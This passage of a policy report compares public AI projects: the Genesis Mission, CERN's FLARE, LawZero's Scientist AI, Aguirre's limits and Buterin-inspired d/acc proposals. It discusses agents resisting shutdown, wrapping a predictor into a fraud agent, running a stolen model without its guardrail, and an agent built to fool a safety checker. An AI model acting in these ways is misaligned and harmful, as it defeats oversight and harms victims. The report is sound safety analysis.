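| A numerical target or a rough target time | 6 | Nuclear energy; the power grid; safety paperwork at nuclear weapons sites; response to nuclear emergencies; materials for weapons; materials with chosen properties |
| A finite task | 2 | Cleaning up nuclear waste; digitising nuclear records |
| A recognisable result with no date | 2 | Fusion power on the grid; quantum algorithms with a proven advantage |
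| Continuing improvement | 13 | Manufacturing; buildings; critical minerals; quantum systems; autonomous laboratories; particle accelerators; fundamental physics; water forecasts; underground energy; nuclear experiments; weapons design and production; detecting nuclear proliferation; tracing nuclear material |
| Leadership over other countries | 3 | Biotechnology; microelectronics; data centres |

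Only eight of the 26 challenges have a number, a target time or a finite amount of work. Digitising the nuclear records has the clearest end, because an inspector could count the boxes still to scan. The cleanup of about 90 million gallons of radioactive waste has a target year of 2040. The challenge on data centres begins with "Winning the AI race", which is an open-ended mandate inside a scientific programme.

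Numerical targets are useful only if they are stated consistently. In the full description of the grid challenge, the promised improvement in the cost and reliability of electricity is "at least 10%", but in the announcement published with it, the figure is "up to 10 percent". A 4% improvement would therefore be consistent with the announcement but fall short of the target in the full description.

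IFP's criticism is similar. It observes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26, and that the department drew most of the challenges from existing projects at its laboratories. IFP also thinks that building a general platform for scientists is a different task from solving particular problems, and doubts that the department can do both well without more money. It recommends choosing a few goals with measurable results in areas where government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and the electricity grid.

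A list that includes something for nearly every laboratory is a poor way to set priorities, and it makes new additions hard to refuse. The department's approach did help Genesis to start quickly, because existing projects already have data and staff. IFP itself acknowledges that a shorter list would cause friction, because members of Congress want money for the laboratories in their own states.

### From 26 challenges to 33

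GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the mission grew in July 2026 to more than 15 agencies and 33 challenges, and represents roughly $5 billion in research investments. That figure does not separate new money from existing funding. NASA joined on 22 July (NASA, 2026). Other new members included the health department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the War Department.

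Much of the expansion is civilian. The Department of Energy's longer list of challenges, *Genesis Mission*, includes childhood cancer, chronic disease and better care for veterans. One health challenge has a specific target, to halve drug development time within ten years. But another new challenge commits the energy and war departments to using AI to design both conventional and nuclear weapons. They want to cut development from years to months and "sustain a decisive advantage in the pace of weapons innovation". That advantage is narrower than the one Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence, but it just as clearly depends on staying ahead of rivals.

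The order partly supports the interpretation that the Genesis Mission went from a scientific programme to a military one within a year. It defines the mission by scientific discovery, and the six fields it names for the first challenges are manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, with no mention of weapons. In February, Gil told Brookhaven's staff that the mission "begins and ends with" better science. Five months later, it covered the design of conventional weapons, which had not been on the first list.

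Other evidence also suggests that national security was part of the mandate from the beginning. The order puts "Security" in the platform's name and refers to its "national security and competitiveness mission". The American Institute of Physics reported at the launch that the Department of Energy had named national security as one of three areas of focus. A fact sheet from the department (2026) describes challenge teams that work across its civilian offices and the NNSA under shared governance. The security share of the list even fell slightly, from eight of 26 challenges to nine of 33, though partly because officials merged several of the nuclear ones.

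The order had always allowed other agencies to propose challenges, so the July expansion did not break any promise in it. But the expansion did change what the mission does, from maintaining and modernising a nuclear arsenal to speeding up the design of weapons in general. The Genesis Mission's officials only had to publish a new list to make this change, whereas CERN's members would have had to amend a treaty to do something similar.

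### Does anything restrict the AI?

The order requires users of the platform to pass vetting and follow the rules on classified information, privacy, cybersecurity and exports. It sets no limit on a model's capability, training compute or freedom to act, and it calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

Later documents add safeguards to individual challenges. For example, the department wants people involved in decisions about reactors and wants weapons experts to remain responsible for the most serious technical judgments. These are useful requirements for how staff use AI in those projects, but they do not set a general rule about what the mission may build.

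Some of the work in Genesis comes close to research that other proposals would restrict. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the 2025 budget law pays for "self-improving" AI models for uses such as designing more efficient chips, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium has a team called "AI Self Improvement". MacAskill's proposed international project would have a monopoly on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design. In Genesis, "self-improving" might mean only that a model learns from each new experiment, which would be much less worrying. The department should explain which it means. The consortium also has a safety and security team, but that team would limit the work only if it had the authority to stop a project.

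The department's recent documents also call AI "Super Intelligence". A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use this name for all AI, so the term does not mean that Genesis is building superintelligence. This usage makes it harder for an outsider to tell from an announcement how capable a system is.

Biology raises a more immediate problem, because a platform that combines biological data, powerful models and automated laboratories could make dangerous pathogens easier to produce as well as help scientists find drugs. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that when the mission began, the government had withdrawn its policy on dual-use biological research and not yet replaced it. The July list includes a challenge on detecting and tracing biological threats. That could help after something has gone wrong, but scientists also need rules about which experiments and models to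 avoid.

### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? It must deliver a working platform, which an outsider could inspect, and progress on 33 challenges. Most of the original 26 had no measurable end. The aim of doubling productivity has a date but no agreed measure, and the yearly review lets officials add new tasks for as long as the mission lasts.

2. What may it not build or do? The order rules out no type of AI and no military use. Its restrictions concern access, secrecy and security, which protect the work from outsiders without limiting what the insiders develop.

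3. Who can widen the mission? The energy secretary and the president's science adviser can do it through the annual review, without a vote in Congress. Congress can refuse extra money, as the House subcommittee did, but that is a weak check on a programme that draws mainly on existing budgets.

4. What money and compute does it have? The department has offered just over $600 million for the platform and the challenges, and has asked for more. Solstice would be a serious machine even by commercial standards. If each of its 100,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could reach MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Scientists would have to give up the whole machine for that time, but no rule in the order would prevent it.

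5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? The order has no separate instruction for this, but it already describes the mission as part of a race. The new weapons challenge says the country "cannot risk falling behind" its adversaries. A university team working on RNA could carry on as before, while the teams working on weapons, chips and data centres would probably face pressure to go faster.

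## Projects limited to scientific models or AI that does not act

The Genesis Mission's order sets no limit on its AI's capabilities, but two other projects with public support limit the AI system itself. CERN plans a model that handles only particle collisions. This limit is easy to check, but it excludes much of what scientists now want from AI. LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal with backing from Canada and Germany, is developing AI that has broad knowledge but no goals of its own. This limit allows far more science than CERN's, but anyone with a copy of the model could undo it with a short program.

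### A model for particle collisions

On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop what CERN calls the first foundation model for collider physics. CERN's Large Hadron Collider makes protons collide, and detectors record signals from the particles that fly out. A chain of specialised algorithms now turns those signals into a list of particles. The new model would learn the whole chain. It would also flag unexpected signals and help physicists evaluate designs for future detectors. CERN expects an upgrade to increase the number of collisions tenfold from around 2030, leaving it with much more data to process.

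The model would learn from billions of simulated collisions. These are already labelled, because the software records which particles it created. But the model may also learn the simulation's mistakes. At a CERN workshop, Wuchterl (2025), in *Large Physics Model*, outlined a way to avoid this, in which the model finds patterns in unlabelled data before it learns from simulations.

*CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) reports that the model, FLARE, will come in two phases. The first covers jets, the narrow sprays of particles that many collisions produce, and the second covers entire collisions. Maurizio Pierini, CERN's AI lead, calls the project "high-risk, high-gain" and accepts that it may not get beyond jets. CERN has not chosen an algorithm. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) adds that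 the partners gave no budget or timetable. Their announcement also contains no terms on who will own the finished model.

A rough estimate of the cost is still possible. Pierini expects FLARE to match the complexity of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and to involve 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. Suppose he means that it will have GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and will train on that many tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the smaller version would need:

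6 × 175 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

The larger version would need ten times as much compute. On Nvidia's H100 chips, the final training run would take about 0.7 million to 7 million GPU-hours and cost €1.5 million to €15 million at €2 an hour. The experiments before it could cost several times more, but the total would still be tiny compared with frontier projects. Even so, FLARE would reach the threshold above which Miotti would let only an international monopoly train AI.

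FLARE will stay narrow only if its training data stay narrow. Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, a news item from the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, describes a Large Physics Model as a counterpart to ChatGPT that would learn from measurements, publications and theory. In an earlier CERN seminar, Nikhef's Sascha Caron had proposed "ChatGPT-like tools" that scientists would own and develop themselves (Caron, in *Large Physics Models and EuCAIF*). A model that learns from publications needs language and would start to resemble a general-purpose model with expertise in physics, whereas one trained only on collisions cannot read a paper or write a program. CERN's announcement describes the narrower version, though both partners hope that their work will later help other sciences.

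### Koukoulopoulos's public AI for researchers

The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos thinks scientists need public access to general-purpose models as well. He wrote *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) in response to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came from an internal model that OpenAI described as significantly more capable than the one it offered the public. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of combined running time.

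Koukoulopoulos proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Researchers would have free basic access to conversational systems and agents. Those with larger projects would apply for teams of agents and more computing power, as astronomers apply for telescope time. He describes the system as public infrastructure and suggests that the EU and Canada are well placed to start it. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, and the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for its AI gigafactories.

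Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons not to leave frontier AI to a few companies. Researchers need strong protection for confidential data. They also need to know that a company's models will not reuse the unpublished ideas in their prompts, a fear heightened by the dispute over Navier–Stokes. Companies compete to announce spectacular results, while science also needs careful checking, proper credit and people who understand the proof. Finally, researchers who work with AI companies can use models that nobody else can buy. He cites Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record on gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.

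A fairly modest public service could solve the problems of confidentiality and reuse by running an existing open model on public computers and keeping the prompts private. Unequal access is much more expensive to fix. If the public system were a year behind the companies' unreleased models, some scientists would still have better models than others. The project would therefore have to match those unreleased models, which is harder than the task CFG set for its €30 billion laboratory.

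Koukoulopoulos's proposal limits who may use the AI and for what, but not how capable it can be. His system would be at the frontier and include agents. Its operators would have considerable power over science, since they would decide which teams got thousands of agents and which got the free basic version.

### Do scientists need general-purpose models?

General-purpose models have weakened one argument for narrow AI, that specialised models such as AlphaFold do the best scientific work. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task biologists usually give to specialised models. In laboratory tests, some designs for each of the five targets showed evidence of binding. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports OpenAI's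 overall success rate as 11%.

Specialised models still helped to supply the protein sequences and choose candidates, but the general model did more of the reasoning and used them as tools. A public laboratory that could build only narrow AI would have such tools without the general system for deciding when to use them. It would lose almost all of AI's usefulness in mathematics, where the main tools are language and logic.

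Narrow models keep an advantage in fields with huge amounts of specialised data. CERN has stored about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, of data from LHC experiments. The LHC's beams cross about 40 million times a second, so nobody could afford to run a large language model on each crossing. A small model that does one job quickly is far cheaper, and a university can afford to retrain it.

Reliability is also easier to measure. Physicists can give FLARE a million simulated collisions that were not in its training data and count its mistakes. Any faults in the simulation would carry over to this test, so the physicists would also have to compare the model's results with real collisions that they understand well. They have no comparable set of known answers for checking a new theory proposed by a general-purpose system.

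The best reason to put a narrow limit in a charter is that inspectors can check it. An inspector could examine a particle physics model's training data and confirm that the model takes in detector signals and produces only particles and their properties. Such a model cannot send an email or write software. But the choice of field matters, because a model that designs pathogens is narrow too. Mistral sells its physics models on a platform that also includes language models and a coding agent, so a customer can connect a narrow model to software that acts.

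A laboratory could keep its own work narrow and rent general-purpose models from companies, as many researchers already do. But it would still have all the problems that Koukoulopoulos wants a public system to solve.

### Scientist AI: knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build AI that has general knowledge but is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the worst dangers come from combining great ability with goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, since both make success more likely. Developers may accidentally create such goals when they reward a model for results or train it to imitate people.

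The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available observations. An inference machine uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability with each answer. The probabilities should be calibrated, which means events it rates at 3% should happen about 3% of the time.

The system considers several theories at once so that it does not become overconfident. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to combine such safeguards, gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose that Scientist AI has two theories about the patch. One has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of serious damage. The other has a 30% chance and implies a 10% risk. The overall risk is:

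0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.1%

If the operators accept risks of up to 1%, Scientist AI would block the patch, while a system that relied only on the more likely theory would approve it.

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI: checking agents in this way, helping human scientists, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. They argue that it could design experiments without becoming an agent. For example, it might predict the result of each possible experiment under rival theories, and researchers could then choose the experiment for which the predictions differ most.

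### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how LawZero wants to train it.

Software first relabels the training text. For example, it turns a sentence in which someone claims that a drug works into a record that this person made the claim. The model must separately estimate the probability that the drug works. The relabeling should let the model learn from what people write without adopting their aims. The developers then train a Predictor to estimate such probabilities. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate steps, like the outline of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true.

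During training, the Predictor never gets a reward for what happens after it answers. It learns from a fixed dataset, and later events can affect it only as new data in a later training run. Separate software withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that this process produces a dangerous Predictor:

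probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest probability, at any level of training error, that a Predictor chosen at random from all possible Predictors with about that error would be dangerous. C is the most by which training could multiply that probability. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training would produce a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

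Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect C to be small because training does not reward the Predictor for influencing the world. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement from a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling software must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm, and they concede that a network might hold knowledge that never appears in its explanations.

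The theorem covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by missing data, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. The theorem is enough to justify funding the research, but a regulator could not yet use it to approve a product.

### Canada and Germany pay for LawZero

LawZero began with US$30 million from private donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025, which LawZero (2025) said would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

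According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for the organisation on 16 September 2026. At C$1.60 to the euro, the maximum is about €190 million, more than the whole RAISE pilot but less than a fifth of EFAI's promised opening budget. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

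LawZero says it is a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments can put pressure on it. Two governments have now promised it up to seven times its initial donations, for their own reasons. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) mentions the investment alongside support for Cohere, a commercial AI company. These aims don't conflict with safety research, but ministers who want a national champion may eventually ask why LawZero's system cannot do what American agents do.

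### Aguirre's tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers build AI tools that are strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but refuse to combine all three. He takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that systems with high levels of all three are the most dangerous.

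AlphaFold is very capable, but only in one field. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Scientist AI would be general and intelligent without being autonomous. This rule would allow all three systems, whereas the strongest commercial agents already combine a good deal of each property. Aguirre would reinforce the rule with strict legal liability for developers who combine all three properties, and with limits on computing power, including a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training. That cap equals MacAskill's threshold and is at least a hundred times what FLARE would need.

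A public laboratory could write Aguirre's rule into its charter if it also defined "high". But some of the three properties are much easier to add than others. A programmer might make a general predictor autonomous in an afternoon, whereas developers trying to make a collision model general would need vast amounts of new data and would practically have to start again.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

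Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what action would best achieve a goal, carries it out, tells the system what happened, and asks again. A program can repeat these steps without a person. A fraudster could use one to get the message most likely to persuade a victim to send money, send it, enter the victim's reply and continue. The program would then pursue the fraudster's goal, even though Scientist AI's Predictor would still have no goal of its own.

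LawZero's guardrail should refuse such requests, but it is separate software, so a thief who copied the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. LawZero would therefore have to keep its best models on its own computers, as CFG proposes for its laboratory's most dangerous models, and watch for suspicious series of questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical safeguards will not be enough and also call for security measures and laws against misuse.

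An agent built this way might be slow and expensive, because the Predictor would have to assess many possible actions at every step. This would deter some users, but chips get cheaper, and a government that wanted a military agent would be willing to pay. Inspection is also much harder than for FLARE. The same Predictor can answer questions or serve as the core of an agent, so inspectors would have to examine the surrounding software and the records of how the Predictor has been used.

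LawZero's own plan puts the Predictor inside systems that act, as a check on them. *AI Safety* supports this but would add independent verification and operational controls, such as limits on what an agent can reach. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such extra layers. For any program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe, someone can build an agent that runs the program on itself, then behaves dangerously if the label is "safe" and safely if the label is "unsafe". The program therefore mislabels that agent.

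This proof rules out a perfect checker, but it is a smaller problem for a cautious one. A checker that answers "unsafe" whenever safety is uncertain would wrongly block a harmless agent, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Operators can also prevent agents from running the checker on themselves. In addition, Scientist AI can judge each action when it is proposed, so it does not have to certify that an agent will always be safe.

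An effective guardrail would make agents safer and easier to sell. Companies might then give them more freedom, including in work nobody would have trusted them with before. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that society not build powerful agents until it can control them, and they propose the guardrail partly in case it builds them sooner.

### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? CERN and Mistral must deliver a model that physicists can test, first on jets and then on whole collisions, though there is no deadline. LawZero must deliver a Predictor that gives honest probabilities, and its researchers would need to measure the quantities in their theorem before an outsider could say that they had succeeded. Koukoulopoulos proposes a permanent service.

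2. What may it not build or do? FLARE's planned training data confine it to particle physics, and CERN's convention forbids military work. LawZero's design forbids training that rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which an inspector could check in the code. That rule does not restrict what customers build around the Predictor. Koukoulopoulos would give researchers agents as well as frontier models.

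3. Who can widen the mission? CERN and Mistral could turn FLARE into a more general model by adding text to its training data, so any final contract should specify the data. LawZero's leaders could change its design, and the Canadian and German governments could press them to do so by attaching conditions to the money.

4. What money and compute does it have? FLARE has no announced budget but should be cheap to train. If LawZero received the full C$300 million and spent half of it on chips at €2 an hour, it would get about 47 million GPU-hours, a little less than half of EFAI's allowance for one year. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, so LawZero will always have a good reason to ask for more.

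5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? CERN's physicists would lose little if someone else built a better model of jets, and could simply use it. LawZero is in a harder position, because a Predictor that checks agents has to understand what those agents are doing. Bengio and colleagues plan to develop simpler safeguards for the near term alongside the full design, so that something is ready at any time. But as agents improve, the Predictor will have to improve with them, and a project that refuses to build agents may still have to keep up with the companies that do.

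## Defensive acceleration as a public programme

A government can also leave the AI unrestricted and limit a project to protective work. The best-known argument for this approach comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin distrusts central power and did not write his essays as a plan for a government. But IFP, the think tank that criticised the Genesis Mission's long list of challenges, has proposed publicly funded projects that draw on his ideas. One project would rewrite vulnerable software, and another would detect new diseases.

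### What Buterin means by d/acc

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay is very harmful. He makes an exception for AI, which he thinks could wipe out humanity or let a small elite control everyone else permanently. He does not expect the profit motive alone to steer research in safe directions, so he wants people to speed up work on technologies that favour defence over attack.

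Buterin's argument is partly political. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it survive while its cantons kept much of the power. People have more reason to accept a powerful protector where attack is easy, and the protector may never give the power back. Buterin says the "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and he divides defence into four fields.

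| Field | What it covers | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weapons and broken supply chains | Satellite internet; tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pathogens | Air filters; germ-killing far-UVC light; open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Digital attacks in which the attacker is easy to identify as such | Hardened operating systems; proofs of identity that reveal nothing else |
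| Information | Disputes in which people disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets; Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts if users across the political spectrum approve |

He prefers tools that protect people whoever is in charge. An air filter removes viruses under any government, but the safety of a system that watches everyone for signs of terrorism depends on who runs it.

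The idea predates the term "defensive acceleration". In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of helpful technology. For example, if the danger is that someone orders the DNA of a deadly virus, software that screens orders makes DNA synthesis itself safer, a vaccine limits the harm if screening fails, and a research method that needs only harmless viruses is a substitute for the risky work. Buterin focuses on defences and adds the condition that they should not concentrate power. MacAskill applies the same principle to the abilities of AI systems.

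AI safety researchers objected that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will have time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. Buterin found this criticism especially compelling, and in a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he suggests two ways to slow that work. One is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI, but perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover all the chips or none.

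He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop about five years later. The defences would have to be ready by then. He would rather limit everyone equally, and he rejects Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a decisive advantage and then impose limits on China, because he thinks it could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralised power.

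### When defence becomes cheaper than attack

D/acc is meant to make defence cheaper relative to attack. Suppose an attack costs $10 and blocking it costs $100. An attacker who spends $1,000 can launch 100 attacks, and the defender needs $10,000 to block them all. If AI cuts the cost of blocking an attack to $5, the defender needs only $500, half of what the attacker spends.

But attackers can use AI too. If their cost per attack falls from 10 to 1, the same budget of 1,000 pays for 1,000 attacks instead of 100, and the defender needs 5,000 to defend against them, even at its own lower cost. The outcome depends on whose costs fall further and who gets the cheaper tools first.

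A defender can also try to make a whole class of attack impossible. Suppose that a safer version of a program costs 2,000 and forces attackers to use other methods that cost 5 per attack. Their budget of 1,000 then covers only 200 attacks. Blocking those costs the defender another 1,000, for a total of 3,000 instead of 5,000. The 2,000 would be wasted if the other methods were as cheap as the old one.

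*Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to IFP's collection of proposals, warns against buying defences too early. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI might suddenly make it affordable. IFP recommends that governments measure AI's progress and reform slow procurement now, so that they can act quickly when the price falls.

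### The Launch Sequence

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began with 16 proposals, nine on science and seven on security. IFP looks for projects that companies have too little reason to pursue and that someone could finish, or at least fully set up, by 2030. It cites as one precedent Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months.

IFP borrows Buterin's logic but trusts the American government more than he does. It wants the United States to use its strong position in AI to shape the technology, and it supports export controls to slow China. Buterin objects to the attitude behind such controls, which is to trust only one's own side. Another of the seven security proposals would protect American AI from theft by foreign states, and so would also protect an American lead.

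In January 2026, IFP asked for new proposals and added a third subject, how institutions should adapt to AI. Its wish list includes equipment to disinfect indoor air and a non-profit that would combine weak warning signs of bioterrorism from DNA suppliers and AI companies. The only project IFP has added to the collection in 2026 is about delivering precision medicines, so the security list still dates from August 2025.

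### Rewriting vulnerable code

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, addresses a weakness of the programming languages C and C++. A faulty program in these languages can read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory it should not touch, which can let attackers run their own code. Such errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The language Rust prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that breaks its memory rules. Android reduced the share of its vulnerabilities caused by memory errors from 76% to 24% in six years.

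Engineers have long known about this remedy, but converting even a moderately sized program by hand takes several person-years. Bradley and Sastry want AI to do most of the work. A new non-profit with a limited life and a few dozen staff would choose open-source libraries, which are shared code that many programs use. It would translate them, check that the new versions behave like the old ones, and help users switch.

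The project would secure 100 million lines of code before 2030. It would cost about $100 million over five years, with the federal government paying $50–75 million and technology companies most of the rest. The plan also allows for a timeline as short as three years. Five years from the proposal in August 2025 would run past the deadline, but a non-profit that started work in January 2027 would have exactly three years.

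The budget comes to $1 a line, which no longer looks unrealistic. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust in 11 days. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the cost of converting 500,000 lines at about $165,000, or 33 cents a line. At that price, the AI work for 100 million lines would cost $33 million. The plan allows about $30 million for services and administration together, so AI prices would have to fall a little further.

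Sumner had two advantages that the non-profit would often lack. Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, quotes him on a test suite with a million checks, which helped him trust code that nobody could read in full. He could also decide to adopt the new version himself. A volunteer who maintains an old C library may have few tests and no wish to learn Rust.

Checking the translation is itself a research problem. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) describes a doctoral project at the University of Bristol. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is funding it with matching public money. The planned system would divide a large program into pieces, translate them with a language model, compare the behaviour of the C and Rust versions and repair any faults. The rules of C leave the effect of some instructions undefined, so it is not always clear what a faithful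 translation should do. The three-year project was due to begin in late 2026, so its final results may arrive just before IFP's deadline.

Bradley and Sastry estimate that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million on average, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. The expected cost of one vulnerability is then:

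0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000

With 70% of vulnerabilities coming from memory errors, a saving of $2 billion implies about 100,000 vulnerabilities in total, or one per 1,000 lines of code. Bradley and Sastry do not defend that number, and the real one could be much lower. But the project would cover its cost with only 5% of the estimated saving, so it could be worthwhile even if most users kept the old code.

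IFP reported in January 2026 that it and other philanthropic funders had given Bradley grants to explore founding the non-profit. IFP mentioned no federal money for the non-profit, although DARPA already funds research on translating C into Rust.

### Detecting new pathogens

PCR, the standard laboratory test for an infection, looks for pathogens that scientists have specified in advance. Metagenomic sequencing breaks up all the genetic material in a sample and reads the fragments, so it can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before. The Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) notes that sequencing might also detect engineered organisms, but that PCR has historically been cheaper.

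Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, another Launch Sequence proposal, argues that sequencing is now cheap enough for a national warning system. An AI model that had learned what normal samples look like would pick out a few hundred strange genetic fragments from the billions that arrive each day, and a second model would predict the shapes of the proteins they encode. An AI agent would then investigate and alert a human expert if, for example, one protein resembled the one that influenza viruses use to infect cells.

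Grimm wants the government to spend up to $100 million a year and build the system in two to three years. Of this, $80 million would go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, for three sources of samples:

- nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, for $44 million;
- aircraft wastewater at six airports, for $10 million; and
- samples from patients with respiratory illnesses who tested negative for known pathogens, for $26 million.

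The CDC would publish the data within 24 hours of producing them. Grimm's simulations suggest that the wastewater programme could detect a new pathogen before 0.04% of travellers had caught it.

The government has taken up part of this. The CDC's 2027 budget request includes money for a "Biothreat Radar", which includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. For 2026, Congress also gave Advanced Molecular Detection, a CDC programme that Grimm would build on, its first budget increase since 2023, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Applauds Congress for Supporting Science in FY26 Funding*. But the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported in May that the CDC's national network for testing wastewater would run out of money unless Congress provided more. That network covers more than 100 million people, and losing it would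 outweigh the benefit of new surveillance at airports.

A warning is also useless unless people act on it. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that cleaner air and voluntary precautions bring to an end within two months. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each infected person would normally infect three others. Air filters halve this number, and masks and home isolation reduce it by a further 40%:

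3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Each infected person now infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. Grimm's system could signal when people should put on masks, but the filters would have to be in the buildings already, and his budget does not pay for them.

### Four objections in four fields

Critics can object that defensive tools also help attackers, that defenders are slow to install them, that a well-defended state may become more aggressive, and that governments should not run d/acc. Each objection is much stronger in some of Buterin's four fields than in others.

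| Objection | Physical | Biological | Cyber | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Strong for missile defence, weak for resilient infrastructure | Strong for AI that analyses pathogens, weak for clean air | Strong for finding flaws, weak for safer code | Moderate: moderation tools can also censor |
| Slow deployment | Strong | Strong | Strong for old systems | Weak |
| Emboldened states | Strong for missile defence | Moderate, if one state keeps a vaccine to itself | Weak for open-source code | Weak |
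| Central power | Moderate | Moderate | Weak for open-source code | Strong |

An AI that finds software flaws for programmers to fix is dual-use, because attackers can use it to find the same flaws. Buterin accepts that some technologies will be hard to classify, but says that the same is true of policies that claim to promote freedom, and that nobody abandons freedom as a goal for that reason. IFP replies that it matters whether defenders find and fix a flaw before attackers use it. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent, found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, and defenders fixed it before the attackers could use it.

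A public project can treat its products and its tools differently. It could publish a rewritten software library, which is of little use to an attacker, but restrict the AI that found flaws in the original, which could be very useful to one. Publishing the library still carries some risk, because an attacker can compare it with the old version to find flaws in computers that still run the old one. In biology, air filters pose little risk of this kind, but someone designing a virus could test it against a public detector and change it until the detector missed it. The CDC could publish its data and keep some detection methods secret, though outsiders would then be less able to scrutinise them.

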